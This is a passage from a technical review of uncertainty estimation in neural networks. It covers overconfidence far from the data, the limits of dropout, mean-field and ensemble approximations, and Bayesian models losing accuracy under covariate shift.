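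The conclusion is stronger than the theorem supports, because the fixed value that uncertainty approaches can be high. The last-layer model for CIFAR-10 levelled off at 17.4 per cent confidence and separated the scaled noise from familiar images perfectly. The theorem does rule out relying on distance alone to make the model uncertain. In an ensemble of five networks with two classes, the members split 5–0, 4–1 or 3–2 far along a ray, which gives a mutual information of 0, 0.72 or 0.97 bits. In any direction where all five agree, the ensemble is certain and remains so however much further out the input moves.

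The usefulness of the fixed value therefore depends on how much the sampled networks disagree. On a small two-dimensional problem, Ulmer and Cinà found wide areas of constant certainty for a single network, dropout and an ordinary ensemble. These areas were less apparent in an anchored ensemble, whose training encourages its members to differ. They acknowledge that diverse models could in theory detect out-of-distribution inputs, though earlier experiments suggest that such models often fail to.

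### What infinite scaling says about real inputs

The theorem for single networks requires inputs that can grow without limit. Pixel values are bounded, so, as Hein and colleagues note, the theorem does not apply directly to images. When they clipped their brightened noise images to the valid range of pixel values, ordinary networks were more than 95 per cent confident on at least 98.7 per cent of these images for every training set. This experiment shows that networks can be highly confident on meaningless images within the valid range too, although the theorem does not imply it.

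The theorems also don't cover most of the ways in which real inputs become unfamiliar. An image of an aeroplane differs from an image of a cat in more than brightness, and the network's function may still bend many times farther out in that direction. The network's confidence on the aeroplane depends on which features the image activates. Many realistic shifts shrink the network's features, whereas scaling enlarges them. The scaling test is therefore more useful for finding a flaw in a model than for showing that the model is reliable.

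Scaling is more realistic for measurements and for time, which have no natural upper limit. In *Bayesian meta-learning for modeling Alzheimer's disease progression*, Hoffmann and Klein (2026) predict a patient's disease stage from a brain scan, the date and the patient's earlier records. They trained on visits from 2005 to 2008 and tested on visits from 2016 to 2025, so the test dates lay far outside the training range. They prove that a ReLU classifier with fixed weights becomes overconfident in this situation, and report that a Bayesian last layer substantially improved the long-term predictions. The long-term test sets contained only 103 observations, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

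### Newer architectures

Many current networks use layer normalisation, which subtracts the mean of a layer's values and divides by their standard deviation. If it follows the first linear layer, it removes almost all information about the scale of a very large input. The logits then approach fixed values as $\alpha$ grows, so the confidence no longer tends to 1.

*Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne, 2025) proves a more general result for infinitely wide networks trained to convergence with squared error. Without layer normalisation, there are training sets for which the expected output grows without limit as the input moves away from the data. A single normalisation layer anywhere in the network keeps the expected output bounded at any distance, for every training set. The bound extends to smooth activation functions such as GELU, a common replacement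 for ReLU. In small experiments on one-dimensional curves, ordinary ReLU networks continued in a straight line beyond the data, while networks with one normalisation layer soon flattened out.

A classifier with bounded logits can still be very confident. If its two logits never exceed 5 in size, the gap between them can still reach 10, which means 99.995 per cent confidence. Normalisation can also hide the change that made an input unusual, because an image a thousand times too bright may produce almost the same logits as the original. The result of Ziomek and colleagues concerns the average output over random initialisations, and it gives no reason to expect equal class probabilities. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) instead adds an extra class, which the classifier predicts for inputs far from the data.

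Experiments with transformers, the architecture behind current language models, have had mixed results. *Unmasking the Chameleons* (2023), a benchmark on medical tables, includes a two-dimensional example in which two conventional networks became more confident farther from the data, while a transformer became more confident in some directions and less in others. *Mitigating Overconfidence in Out-of-Distribution Detection by Capturing Extreme Activations* (2024), which scales single variables in real patient records, also treats transformers for tables as only marginally affected by overconfidence. For images, however, *Mitigating Transformer Overconfidence via Lipschitz Regularization* (Ye, Ma and colleagues, 2023) describes transformers as prone to overconfidence and attributes this to the standard attention mechanism, which barely preserves distances between inputs. The straight-line argument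 does not apply to attention, which multiplies quantities that all depend on the input, so a transformer's confidence far from its data has to be measured case by case.

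## What is lost when the posterior is approximated

A Gaussian distribution over the weights can keep a classifier's confidence below 100 per cent far from the data even if it does not resemble the posterior. The model can still be certain where exact inference would be uncertain. The clearest example is a gap between two groups of training points, where two popular approximations can be as confident as they are at the training points themselves.

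### Why nobody computes the exact posterior

Bayes' rule divides by $p(\mathcal D)$, an integral over every possible weight setting. Even for a tiny network with 100 weights, a grid with ten values per weight would have $10^{100}$ points. The posterior also has many separate peaks, partly because swapping two hidden units along with their weights leaves the function unchanged. A single layer of 50 hidden units has about $3\times10^{64}$ equivalent orderings.

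Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) avoids the integral by drawing samples. It treats a weight setting as the position of a particle on a landscape that is low where the posterior density is high. In each round, the particle gets a random push $r$ and the computer follows its motion in many small steps. In a perfect simulation, the total energy would stay constant:

$$H(w,r)=-\log p(w\mid\mathcal D)+\tfrac12\lVert r\rVert^2.$$

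If the energy has risen by $\Delta H$ at the end, the method accepts the new position with probability $e^{-\Delta H}$ (about 90 per cent when $\Delta H = 0.1$) and otherwise stays where it was. This probability depends only on the difference in energy, so $p(\mathcal D)$ cancels. With enough rounds, the samples follow the exact posterior.

HMC requires an enormous amount of computation. In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) ran it on a 20-layer image classifier using 512 specialised processors, and a single sample could take tens of thousands of passes through the training data. The samples were still imperfect, because some individual weights differed greatly between runs, although one run captured nearly the same variation as several for about 91 per cent of the predicted probabilities on CIFAR-10. HMC is therefore a reference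 for judging methods that need less computation, and few people could use it in a product.

### Three cheaper substitutes

*Variational inference* replaces sampling with optimisation. The modeller chooses a family of simple distributions $q(w)$ and searches for the member with the smallest Kullback-Leibler divergence from the posterior. This is equivalent to maximising the evidence lower bound,

$$\mathcal L(q)=\sum_i\mathbb E_q\big[\log p(y_i\mid f(x_i;w))\big]-\mathrm{KL}\big(q(w)\,\Vert\,p(w)\big).$$

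The first term rewards a good fit to the training data, and the second penalises distance from the prior. In the *mean-field* version, $q$ is a product of independent Gaussians, one for each weight, so it cannot represent correlations between weights.

A model with two weights, $f(x)=w_1x_1+w_2x_2$, illustrates what can be lost. Suppose the data determine the sum of the weights well and their difference poorly, so that each weight has a posterior variance of 1 and their correlation is −0.9. The exact variance of the output is 0.2 at the familiar input $(1,1)$ and 3.8 at the unfamiliar input $(1,-1)$. The best mean-field Gaussian gives each weight a variance of 0.19, which makes the output variance 0.38 at both inputs. The approximation slightly overstates the variance at the familiar input and loses nine tenths of the variance at the unfamiliar one.

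*Monte Carlo dropout* needs only an ordinary network trained with dropout, which switches off random units during training. Gal and Ghahramani (2016), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, proposed leaving dropout on at prediction time, running the network $T$ times and using the spread of the outputs $f_1,\dots,f_T$:

$$\hat v(x_*)=\tau^{-1}+\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^T f_t(x_*)^2-\Big(\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^T f_t(x_*)\Big)^2,$$

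where $\tau^{-1}$ is the noise variance. They showed that dropout training approximately carries out variational inference, with a $q$ in which each unit's outgoing weights are either at their trained values or all zero. But the modeller usually fixes the dropout rate in advance. If a model $f(x)=wx$ drops its one weight 10 per cent of the time, the standard deviation from dropout is always a third of the mean prediction, whether the training set has ten examples or ten million.

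A *deep ensemble* is a set of networks trained separately on the same data from different random starting weights. The prediction is their average, and their disagreement represents epistemic uncertainty. Gillis and Trappenberg describe ensembles as the de facto gold standard for uncertainty in deep learning, although their advantage narrows once the individual networks are well calibrated. An ensemble is a crude approximation of the posterior because each member sits near one peak and contains no information about the peak's width, and training may not reach different peaks in proportion to their posterior probability.

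### A gap between two clusters

In *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks*, Foong, Burt and colleagues (2020) set two criteria for methods that choose an approximation from a family of distributions. The family must contain a good approximation to the posterior, and the method must then select a good one. They judge an approximation by its predictions, because very different distributions over weights can give similar distributions over functions.

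For networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, they prove that two common families can fail the first criterion. With Monte Carlo dropout on the hidden units but not on the inputs, the variance $\mathbb V[f(x)]$ is convex in $x$, so it cannot exceed the larger of its two endpoint values anywhere on the line segment between any two points.

With an independent Gaussian for every weight, the limit is looser:

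$$\mathbb V[f(r)]\le\mathbb V[f(p)]+\mathbb V[f(q)].$$

This holds for a point $r$ on the segment between $p$ and $q$ if the segment passes through the origin and $r$ is closer to the origin than both ends. It also holds if the segment crosses a plane $x_d=0$ at right angles and $r$ is closer to that plane than both ends.

The example has one input variable and two noisy observations, at $x=-1$ and $x=1$, with noise variance 0.01. The table compares the uncertainty under the exact posterior of an infinitely wide ReLU network with the most uncertainty that the two families allow if they match that posterior at the observations. Under the prior, the hidden weights and biases have equal variances, there is no output bias, and the network's output has a standard deviation of 1 at $x=0$.

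| Distribution | Standard deviation at −1 and 1 | Standard deviation at 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact posterior | 0.10 | 0.37 |
| Independent Gaussians | 0.10 | At most 0.14 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.10 | At most 0.10 |

More data at the same two places makes the mismatch worse. With 100 observations at each point, the exact standard deviation falls to 0.01 at the data but stays at 0.37 in the middle, where it can now be at most 0.014 under independent Gaussians.

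### Why independent weights cannot make a bump

The proof splits the variance according to the weights $u$ of the first layer:

$$\mathbb V[f(x)]=\mathbb E_u\big[\mathbb V[f(x)\mid u]\big]+\mathbb V_u\big[\mathbb E[f(x)\mid u]\big].$$

Once $u$ is fixed, each hidden unit receives a linear function $a_j(x)$ of the input. The outgoing weights $v_j$ are independent, so their variances simply add:

$$\mathbb V[f(x)\mid u]=\mathbb V[b]+\sum_j\mathbb V[v_j]\max(0,a_j(x))^2.$$

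Each term in the sum is zero on one side of a boundary and rises as a parabola on the other, so it is convex, and a sum of convex functions is convex. Dropout leaves the first layer fixed, so the second part of the split is zero, which completes the proof for dropout.

For independent Gaussians, the second part is a weighted sum of the variances of individual hidden units. Along a line through the origin, each unit's variance rises with distance on one side, where it is at least as high as at the same distance on the other side. At a point $r$ near the origin, the unit's variance therefore cannot exceed its variance at whichever of $p$ and $q$ lies on that side. Summing over the units bounds the second part at $r$ by the sum of the variances at $p$ and $q$.

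Correlated weights can avoid the limit because their contributions can cancel. Take

$$f(x)=v_1\max(0,x+1)+v_2\max(0,x)+v_3\max(0,x-1).$$

If the weights keep the proportions $1:-2:1$, the function is a tent over the inputs from −1 to 1, with random height, and is zero elsewhere. When the height has variance 1, the output variances at −1, 0 and 1 are 0, 1 and 0. Independent weights with the same individual variances give 0, 1 and 8. MacKay noted in 1992 that the Laplace approximation needed a full covariance matrix to produce uncertainty away from the data. *Martingale Posterior Neural Networks for Fast Sequential Decision Making* (2025) reports a similar pattern with a different method. A rank-one covariance, which allows only one pattern of joint variation, gave no extra uncertainty in the gap, while higher ranks restored it.

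The limit for independent Gaussians depends on where the origin is. It covers the whole gap between clusters at −1 and 1, but does not apply to a gap between 1 and 3. It also weakens as the number of input dimensions grows. For a box centred on the origin, applying the theorem repeatedly bounds the variance inside by the sum of the variances at all the corners, and a box in ten dimensions has 1,024 corners.

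### Is the approximation to blame?

A linear model has convex variance even with exact inference, so the theorems alone do not show that an approximation has lost anything. To test for a loss, Foong and colleagues fitted a network with 50 hidden units to two clusters of points in the plane and compared four methods. HMC and the infinite-width GP gave almost indistinguishable results, with much more uncertainty between the clusters than at them. Mean-field inference and dropout were as confident between the clusters as at them. Because the finite network had the same prior under each inference method, the loss of uncertainty came from the approximations.

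A second hidden layer removes this limitation from both families. Foong and colleagues prove that, with either family, a wide enough network with two hidden layers can approximate any continuous mean function and any continuous, non-negative variance function on a bounded region. For the Gaussian family, the construction needs only two units in the second hidden layer. The earlier weights have almost no variance, so both units compute nearly fixed functions. One unit supplies the desired mean. The other computes $\sqrt{h(x)}$, where $h(x)$ is the desired variance, and its outgoing weight has mean 0 and variance 1, so it contributes a variance of $h(x)$. The result covers the mean and variance at each input, but not the correlations between outputs at different inputs.

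The second criterion still failed in their experiments. They divided the standard deviation of the infinite-width GP by that of each approximation along the line through the two clusters. The ratio was often around ten in the gap and somewhat below one at the clusters, the same pattern as in the two-weight example. Adding layers did not remove this pattern. When they started the optimisation from weights that already gave the right uncertainty in the gap, maximising the evidence lower bound destroyed it.

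The bound helps explain this. Its first term evaluates the network only at training inputs, and its second compares the approximate posterior over weights with the prior over weights, so neither directly rewards uncertainty in the gap. *Generalized Variational Inference in Function Spaces* (2022) uses distributions over functions instead, and its method did become uncertain between the same two clusters.

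*Liberty or Depth* (2020) gives a more optimistic view of mean-field inference in deep networks. In its experiments, a network with three hidden layers of 100 units showed significant uncertainty in a gap where a network with one hidden layer showed little, though still less uncertainty than HMC. *Understanding Approximation for Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks* (2022), which describes the same comparison, adds that the researchers tried a range of settings for the balance between prior and data, whereas Foong and colleagues kept the standard balance. Depth can therefore help, but a user cannot assume that a deep mean-field network keeps the uncertainty of its exact posterior.

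### Choosing which examples to label

In active learning, a model selects the examples to be labelled, so false confidence affects what it learns next. Foong and colleagues tested this on data from a ship's propulsion system, with 11,934 examples and 14 input variables. Each model began with five labelled examples and added 50 more, one at a time, always choosing the example with the highest predictive variance. The table gives the test error, scaled so that always predicting the mean scores about 1.

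| Method | One layer, chosen | One layer, random | Four layers, chosen | Four layers, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infinite-width GP | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.16 |
| Mean-field | 0.94 | 0.15 | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| Dropout | 0.69 | 0.22 | 0.45 | 0.47 |

Choosing examples rather than drawing them at random cut the GP's error to about a third, but raised the error of the mean-field network with one hidden layer sixfold. The data form clusters at different distances from the origin, and this network kept choosing from the outer clusters instead of the inner ones, as the theorem would suggest. Dropout failed because its uncertainty did not fall at clusters it had already sampled heavily.

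This example demonstrates a failure but is little evidence of how common such failures are. Foong and colleagues chose the dataset because active learning with approximate BNNs had failed on it. In the broader 2026 benchmark by Hofman and colleagues, most uncertainty methods did not beat random selection on two other tabular datasets, and total uncertainty was consistently a better guide than epistemic uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty may therefore be a poor guide to which points to label, even without a problem with uncertainty in the gaps between training data.

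### Gaps and regions beyond the data

The theorems bound uncertainty between data points but allow it to grow without limit outside them. A method can therefore pass a test beyond the data and fail in a gap. In their main regression example, Gal and Ghahramani trained on part of a record of atmospheric carbon dioxide and predicted beyond that part, where dropout gave implausible values but also indicated that they were uncertain. *'In-Between' Uncertainty in Bayesian Neural Networks* (2019) instead tested gaps, by removing a middle range from standard regression datasets. Mean-field inference did well on the usual random test sets but could fail catastrophically in these gaps.

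Later experiments showed that dropout can fail both between and beyond the training data. Djupskås, Riemer-Sørensen and Stasik (2025), in *Unreliable Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty Estimation*, fitted one-dimensional curves with no training data between −0.5 and 0.5. A GP and a BNN sampled with a variant of HMC became less certain in the gap and beyond the data, while a dropout network with two hidden layers had nearly constant variance everywhere. The three models also had different priors, so this comparison isolates the effect of the approximation less cleanly than that of Foong and colleagues. Combining dropout networks trained from different random starts gave a more suitable uncertainty profile, and switching dropout off in that combination brought it closer still to the Bayesian models, so the useful variation came from retraining.

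Mean-field inference can also make epistemic uncertainty look aleatoric. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* tested classifiers on two interlocking crescents of points after removing a square from the middle of the training data. The mean-field network's uncertainty in the missing square appeared as expected entropy, the aleatoric part, so a detector based on mutual information would have missed the gap. HMC most cleanly separated uncertainty caused by class overlap from uncertainty caused by missing data. Yet HMC and mean-field inference both had a calibration error of 0.032 on held-out points, so that score did not reveal the difference.

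In the regression example from the same work, the 95 per cent intervals of a GP, a mean-field BNN and an ensemble each contained about 95 per cent of the true values inside the training range. This was no longer true for any of the three once the test included points outside that range.

### Do ensembles keep the uncertainty?

Neither theorem limits a deep ensemble, because training sets each member's weights jointly, so different weights may be correlated across members. Izmailov and colleagues found that, on image and text classifiers, the predictions of deep ensembles were closer to those of HMC than standard variational inference's were, though still distinct. This fits the ImageNet results described earlier, where a deep ensemble detected far OOD images better than both a single network and a mean-field BNN did.

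*Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026) points out that an ensemble does not compare a new input with the training inputs. It becomes uncertain in an unfamiliar region only if its members happen to extrapolate differently. The members are trained on the same data, so their disagreement reflects only the randomness of training. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) compared the variation from this randomness with the variation from drawing a different training set, and found that training randomness appeared to account for most of the total.

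Ensemble members can also share a mistake. In *Uncertainty Quantification for AI-Driven Crash Simulation Surrogates* (2026), ten networks predicted how a car's bumper beam deforms. Their 95 per cent intervals contained the true value only 42.2 per cent of the time on average, and 5 per cent of the time in the worst of five test runs. In that run, nine of the ten networks agreed almost perfectly and had the same bias. Disagreement between members cannot reveal an error they all make, and adding more members trained in the same way would not help.

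An ensemble's uncertainty may even shrink as inputs move further from the training data. Kurniawan, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Comparative study of ensemble-based uncertainty quantification methods for neural network interatomic potentials*, trained networks to predict the energy of carbon structures, then stretched and compressed the structures beyond anything in the training set. They built sets of 100 models in four ways: from different random starts, from resampled data, with dropout, and from successive stages of one training run. With all four methods, disagreement among the models' predictions rose modestly at first, more slowly than the error, then levelled off or fell while the error kept growing.

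The reason is unclear. These networks used a bounded activation function, so their hidden units could have reached their limits far from the data and stopped responding to the input. But many units were also at their limits on familiar structures, where this explanation would not apply, and a different architecture showed similar behaviour. Raising the dropout rate widened the uncertainty, but at 80 per cent the network could no longer learn the shape of the energy curve. Rising disagreement was a useful sign that the models had begun to extrapolate, but they could also extrapolate while disagreement stayed low.

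The best approximation also depends on the purpose. In *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026) compared fourteen methods on images that many people had labelled, which let them estimate each prediction's *regret*, its excess error over the best possible predictor. A good epistemic score should be high where regret is high. The methods ranked very differently on this test than on OOD detection or active learning, and some pairs swapped places between the top and the bottom. An ensemble's success at detecting unfamiliar images is therefore weak evidence that the disagreement among its members measures how much its predictions could improve.

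## When prior uncertainty lowers accuracy on shifted inputs

More faithful posterior sampling can make predictions worse under covariate shift, where inputs still have a correct label, because it preserves uncertainty that approximate methods can lose. Izmailov and colleagues used HMC to sample a 20-layer CIFAR-10 classifier, which was over 5 percentage points more accurate than a MAP network on normal test images. On the most heavily pixelated versions of those images, its accuracy was only 44 per cent, compared with 69 per cent for the MAP network, even though people can still recognise the objects.

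To explain this, Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues sampled smaller networks with HMC and compared them with MAP networks and deep ensembles in *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (2021). In one experiment, they trained networks on MNIST's handwritten digits and tested them on photographs of house numbers (SVHN). The convolutional BNN was nearly 20 percentage points less accurate than the MAP network, although all methods did about equally well with fully connected networks. On digits with added fog or brightness, a convolutional BNN with a heavy-tailed prior did no better than chance, while a deep ensemble remained more than 90 per cent accurate.

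The loss of accuracy depends on the type of shift. BNNs were competitive on rotated, sheared or shifted digits. A BNN trained on CIFAR-10 also beat the MAP network on STL-10, another collection of natural photographs, though a deep ensemble beat both.

### Pixels that are always black

Many pixels near the border of an MNIST image are black, with value zero, in every training example. A hidden unit in the first layer multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results, so the weight on such a pixel has no effect on the output, and the likelihood is the same whatever its value. Call this weight $w_k$ and all the others $w_{\text{rest}}$. If the prior makes $w_k$ independent of the others, Bayes' rule gives

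$$p(w_k,w_{\text{rest}}\mid\mathcal D)=p(w_k)\,p(w_{\text{rest}}\mid\mathcal D).$$

The central lemma in the explanation is that the posterior for $w_k$ is exactly its prior, however many images the training set contains.

The random weight does no harm until a test image has a non-black border. Suppose 100 border pixels were always zero in training, their weights have a prior standard deviation of 0.1, and the pixels contain noise with a standard deviation of 3 in the test image. The input to each hidden unit then shifts by a random amount with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{100\times0.1^2\times3^2}=3$.

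In a linear model these shifts would average out. If a test input leaves the region of the training data by a vector $v$, the prediction changes by $w^\top v$, which has mean zero and variance $v^\top\Sigma_0v$, where $\Sigma_0$ is the prior covariance, so the mean prediction stays the same and the error bars widen. In a ReLU network, zero-mean shifts can change the average output. A unit whose input is −1 should output zero, but after a random shift with standard deviation 3 its average output is about 0.76, so later layers receive signals they never received in training.

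A bright enough border pixel can stop the digit from affecting the predicted class. Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues prove that, if the weights are bounded and one logit clearly exceeds the rest, the class each sampled network predicts eventually depends only on that network's weights as the pixel gets brighter.

### Other dependencies between pixels

An engineer could simply delete pixels that never vary, but the same problem arises whenever the training inputs satisfy a linear equation $\sum_jc_jx_j=c_0$. If the first layer's weights and biases have independent Gaussian priors with equal variance, the posterior for the combination $\sum_jc_jw_j-c_0b$ equals its prior. For example, suppose two neighbouring pixels are always equal. Their contribution to a hidden unit is

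$$w_1x_1+w_2x_2=\tfrac12(w_1+w_2)(x_1+x_2)+\tfrac12(w_1-w_2)(x_1-x_2).$$

The last term is zero throughout training, so the data provide information about the sum of the weights but not their difference, which remains random. When noise makes the two pixels unequal, the last term multiplies the gap between them by this random weight difference.

In a convolutional layer, the problem depends on whether the small patches of the training images satisfy a linear equation. Black borders alone do not cause it, because the layer applies the same small filter all over the image. Moving a digit sideways leaves its patches almost unchanged, whereas Gaussian noise breaks the dependencies between neighbouring pixels. This difference matches which corruptions BNNs handled well.

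Izmailov and colleagues tested the explanation by adding noise only along chosen directions in image space. Noise along the 50 directions in which the training images varied least barely affected the MAP network but hurt the BNN. The two were similarly robust to noise along the 50 directions of greatest variation. Very small training sets also lack variation along many directions, and the BNN trained on them did worse than MAP even without a shift. With 50 training digits, the BNN's accuracy was 53.4 per cent, compared with 66.4 per cent for MAP, but with 1,000 digits both were about 90 per cent accurate.

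### Why ordinary training escapes

For a weight that does not affect the likelihood, the MAP objective reduces to the penalty term $-w_k^2/2\sigma_0^2$, which is largest at zero. MAP training therefore sets the weight to zero, so noise in that pixel does not affect the network's output. Ordinary training stayed fairly robust even without weight decay, because such weights remain at their initial values, which are small in most networks. Larger initial values reduced accuracy on most corruptions.

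Deep ensembles are robust for the same reason, since each member approximates a MAP solution. If every member gives zero weight to a pixel that the training data never tested, the ensemble keeps its accuracy by ignoring that pixel, but its members also cannot disagree about the pixel's effect.

Mean-field inference also avoids part of the problem. It has enough freedom to match the prior for a single black pixel, but it cannot represent a combination of weights that varies freely while another combination is fixed. In the earlier two-weight example, this removed nine tenths of the variance at an unfamiliar input. Here the same loss helps accuracy, as these results for a fully connected network on MNIST illustrate:

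| Test images | MAP | Mean-field | HMC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 98.5% | 97.9% | 98.2% |
| Gaussian noise | 70.6% | 62.5% | 43.2% |
| Motion blur | 86.7% | 82.2% | 82.1% |
| Brightness | 50.6% | 68.9% | 22.3% |
| Stripes | 34.1% | 47.7% | 34.8% |

A method can therefore look better under corruption because it approximates the posterior less faithfully.

### Is the sampler to blame?

In *This paper claims to sample the Bayesian posterior of NN training*, Lucius Bushnaq argues that the original HMC study did not sample the true posterior. The study's chains, or separate sampling runs, agreed well in their predictions but less well in their weights. Bushnaq suspects that the chains spent too much time in small regions of weight space whose networks generalise poorly. He describes the HMC networks as generalising worse than ordinary ones overall, but in the study they did better on normal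 test images and worse only on shifted ones.

Sharma, Farquhar and colleagues (2022) similarly conclude in *Do Bayesian Neural Networks Need To Be Fully Stochastic?* that even the best available inference methods, which need more computation than is practical, do not represent the posterior faithfully.

The lemma describes the exact posterior, so it does not depend on the sampler. It also offers a rare chance to check HMC against a known answer: along directions in which the training images hardly varied, the sampled weights matched the prior almost exactly, as the lemma predicts. However, the lemma does not determine how much accuracy a network will lose, so that amount remains uncertain under exact inference.

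### Did the networks signal their doubt?

Lower accuracy would matter less if users could see it in the BNN's probabilities. One test is the log-likelihood, the average logarithm of the probability given to the correct label. With ten classes, giving each class equal probability scores −2.3, while a confident mistake that gives the correct class a probability of 0.1 per cent scores −6.9. A network that was often wrong could therefore still score reasonably well if its confidence was suitably low.

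On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, the small convolutional BNN had a better average log-likelihood and calibration error than the MAP network, but it did much worse than deep ensembles when the corruption was heavy. At the strongest level of pixelation and of impulse noise, which replaces random pixels with extreme values, it did worse than the MAP network on both measures. The larger 20-layer BNN also had a slightly worse average log-likelihood than MAP at the strongest corruption level. Users could get some warning from the probabilities on average, but could not rely on it for every type of corruption.

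Accepting the lower accuracy and using a BNN only to flag unusual inputs would mean rejecting many images that an ordinary network classifies correctly. Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues also argue that a good representation of uncertainty should not leave a model very uncertain about an image that is only slightly unusual and still clearly recognisable.

### Priors matched to the training inputs

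The proposed remedy is to give small prior variance to weight combinations that the training inputs leave undetermined. If $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the training inputs, the *EmpCov* prior for the first layer's weights is

$$p(w)=\mathcal N(0,\ \alpha\Sigma+\epsilon I),$$

where $\alpha$ sets the overall scale and $\epsilon$ is a small positive number. For an always-black pixel, the prior variance is just $\epsilon$, so sampled weights stay close to zero. The prior uses the training inputs but not their labels. For convolutional layers, $\Sigma$ is the covariance of image patches.

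On MNIST, this prior raised a convolutional network's accuracy from 32.7 to 58.3 per cent under Gaussian noise and from 90.7 to 96.5 per cent under impulse noise. It helped little with fog and brightness, which shift the average pixel value. Adding a constant $c$ to every pixel changes a filter's output by $c$ times the sum of the filter's weights. A second prior, *SumFilter*, therefore favours filters whose weights sum to nearly zero. It matched or beat MAP on all but two of the MNIST corruptions tested.

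Neither prior is a general solution. On CIFAR-10 images with altered contrast, the BNN with EmpCov still did worse than MAP. In another test, ten pixels encoded the label during training but not afterwards. EmpCov lowered the fully connected BNN's accuracy on this test from 90.8 to 87.0 per cent, because those pixels varied a lot in training and the prior therefore allowed them large weights.

EmpCov improves accuracy by treating whatever did not vary in training as unimportant. This works well for noise in the border of a digit image, but a minus sign written there would also have almost no effect on the output, and the network could be just as confident as before. *Robustness to corruption in pre-trained Bayesian neural networks* (2022) contrasts EmpCov with an older alternative, the Zellner g-prior, which enlarges weights in low-variance directions so that all input directions have the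 same effect on the output. This prior should make a network more sensitive to both the minus sign and the noise.

### When the right prior is confident beyond the data

D'Angelo and Henning describe the same conflict using exact inference on data with a known periodic pattern. They compare a squared-exponential kernel with a periodic one, whose usual form is

$$k(x,x')=s^2\exp\!\Big(-\frac{2\sin^2(\pi\lvert x-x'\rvert/P)}{\ell^2}\Big),$$

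where $P$ is the period. Under this prior, function values a whole number of periods apart are identical, so the model continues the pattern indefinitely with narrow error bars. The squared-exponential model becomes uncertain outside the data.

The periodic kernel had a mean squared error of 0.014 on held-out data, compared with 0.029 for the squared exponential. Both errors varied by more than half their value, so the ratio is only approximate. The periodic model also had a higher marginal likelihood, which is the probability of the training labels averaged over the prior. Its log marginal likelihood was about 4 higher on average, which corresponds to a factor of nearly 60. A modeller who used either criterion would therefore choose the periodic kernel, which cannot detect OOD inputs.

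D'Angelo and Henning relate this to PAC-Bayes bounds, which are upper limits on a model's expected error on new data from the same distribution. These bounds are tighter when the posterior stays close to the prior, which favours a prior concentrated on functions like the true one. But high uncertainty away from the training data requires a prior spread over many functions that fit that data and differ elsewhere.

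The confidence is justified only if the assumed pattern continues. Suppose the true period is 10.1 and the model has it fixed at 10. The error is negligible near the data, but about 505 units away the model is half a period off and predicts peaks where there are troughs, with error bars as narrow as before. Training data from a short interval might not reveal the mistake.

### Accuracy and uncertainty at the same input

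In GP regression, the conflict follows from what the variance means. If the prior and the noise model are correct,

$$\mathbb E\big[(f(x_*)-m(x_*))^2\mid\mathcal D\big]=v(x_*),$$

so the posterior variance is the expected squared error of the mean prediction. A correct model cannot have wide error bars and small average errors at the same input. What users want is low uncertainty on a cartoon cat and high uncertainty on an aeroplane, which requires a prior that treats these two departures from the training data differently. D'Angelo and Henning stress that the training data cannot make this choice where they have no coverage.

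Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *The Best of Both Worlds*, derive a related limit for classifiers. Let $R$ be the cross-entropy loss on corrupted familiar images, and $U$ the average cross-entropy between an even split over $K$ classes and the prediction on foreign images. Their bound has the form

$$R\ \ge\ C-\sqrt{2\,(U-\log K)}-2d,$$

where $C$ is a constant. The number $d$ measures how differently the available networks can behave on the two kinds of image. A perfectly even split on every foreign image gives $U=\log K$, which makes the lower limit on $R$ as high as possible. Zhang and colleagues argue that $d$ is limited because some foreign images closely resemble familiar ones. If the networks can tell the two kinds apart well, however, $d$ may be large enough for the bound to rule out nothing. The bound does fit the accuracy that networks often lose on noisy images after training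 to be uncertain on outliers.

Their proposed solution keeps the class probabilities as they are and expresses doubt about them separately. The network outputs a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over class probabilities. With two classes, the parameters (90, 10) and (9, 1) both give an average probability of 90 per cent for cat, but the standard deviations are 3 and 9 percentage points respectively. A detector can use this spread without changing the predicted class. On CIFAR-10, the method accepted 5.9 per cent of foreign images at the usual threshold, compared with 42.0 per cent for an ordinary network, and its accuracy on noisy images was slightly higher, at 88.0 against 87.4 per cent. The method needed a collection of outliers for training.

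This separation is limited if a detector measures disagreement by mutual information, which cannot exceed predictive entropy. If a prediction stays at 90 per cent cat, the disagreement can be at most 0.47 bits. A safety rule that uses only the class probabilities would not benefit from the separation at all.

Making only the last layer Bayesian is another compromise, since with two classes the last-layer Laplace approximation lowers confidence without changing the predicted class. But if MAP training has set the first-layer weights on border pixels to zero, a change in those pixels does not reach the last layer and so does not increase the model's uncertainty. Sharma and colleagues found, across four inference methods and eight datasets, no systematic benefit in predictive performance from making every weight random.

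### A prior that depends on the test input

Slavutsky and Blei (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in the Presence of Distribution Shifts*, start from a problem much like the black pixels. If an input variable is constant in training, a logistic regression cannot separate its coefficient from the intercept. They replace the fixed prior $p(w)$ with one that depends on the training inputs and the new input. For two classes, this prior multiplies factors of $p(1-p)$, one for each input, where $p$ is the predicted probability of one class. At the new input, the factor is 0.25 for an even split and 0.045 for a logit of 3, so the prior favours weights that give an uncertain prediction there.

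Slavutsky and Blei approximate the resulting posterior with a network that takes the new input into account. To train it without data from the future shift, they draw many small random subsets of the training set, some of which differ noticeably from the full set. The method was more accurate than three distance-based alternatives in all six of their image experiments, three of which used corrupted CIFAR-10.

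In those three experiments, however, 10 per cent of the training images already had the corruption that affected 90 per cent of the test images, so the random subsets could include examples of the shift. If a border pixel were black in every training image, it would be black in every subset too, and the method would have to extrapolate from other kinds of variation.

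## What more data and larger models do to the uncertainty

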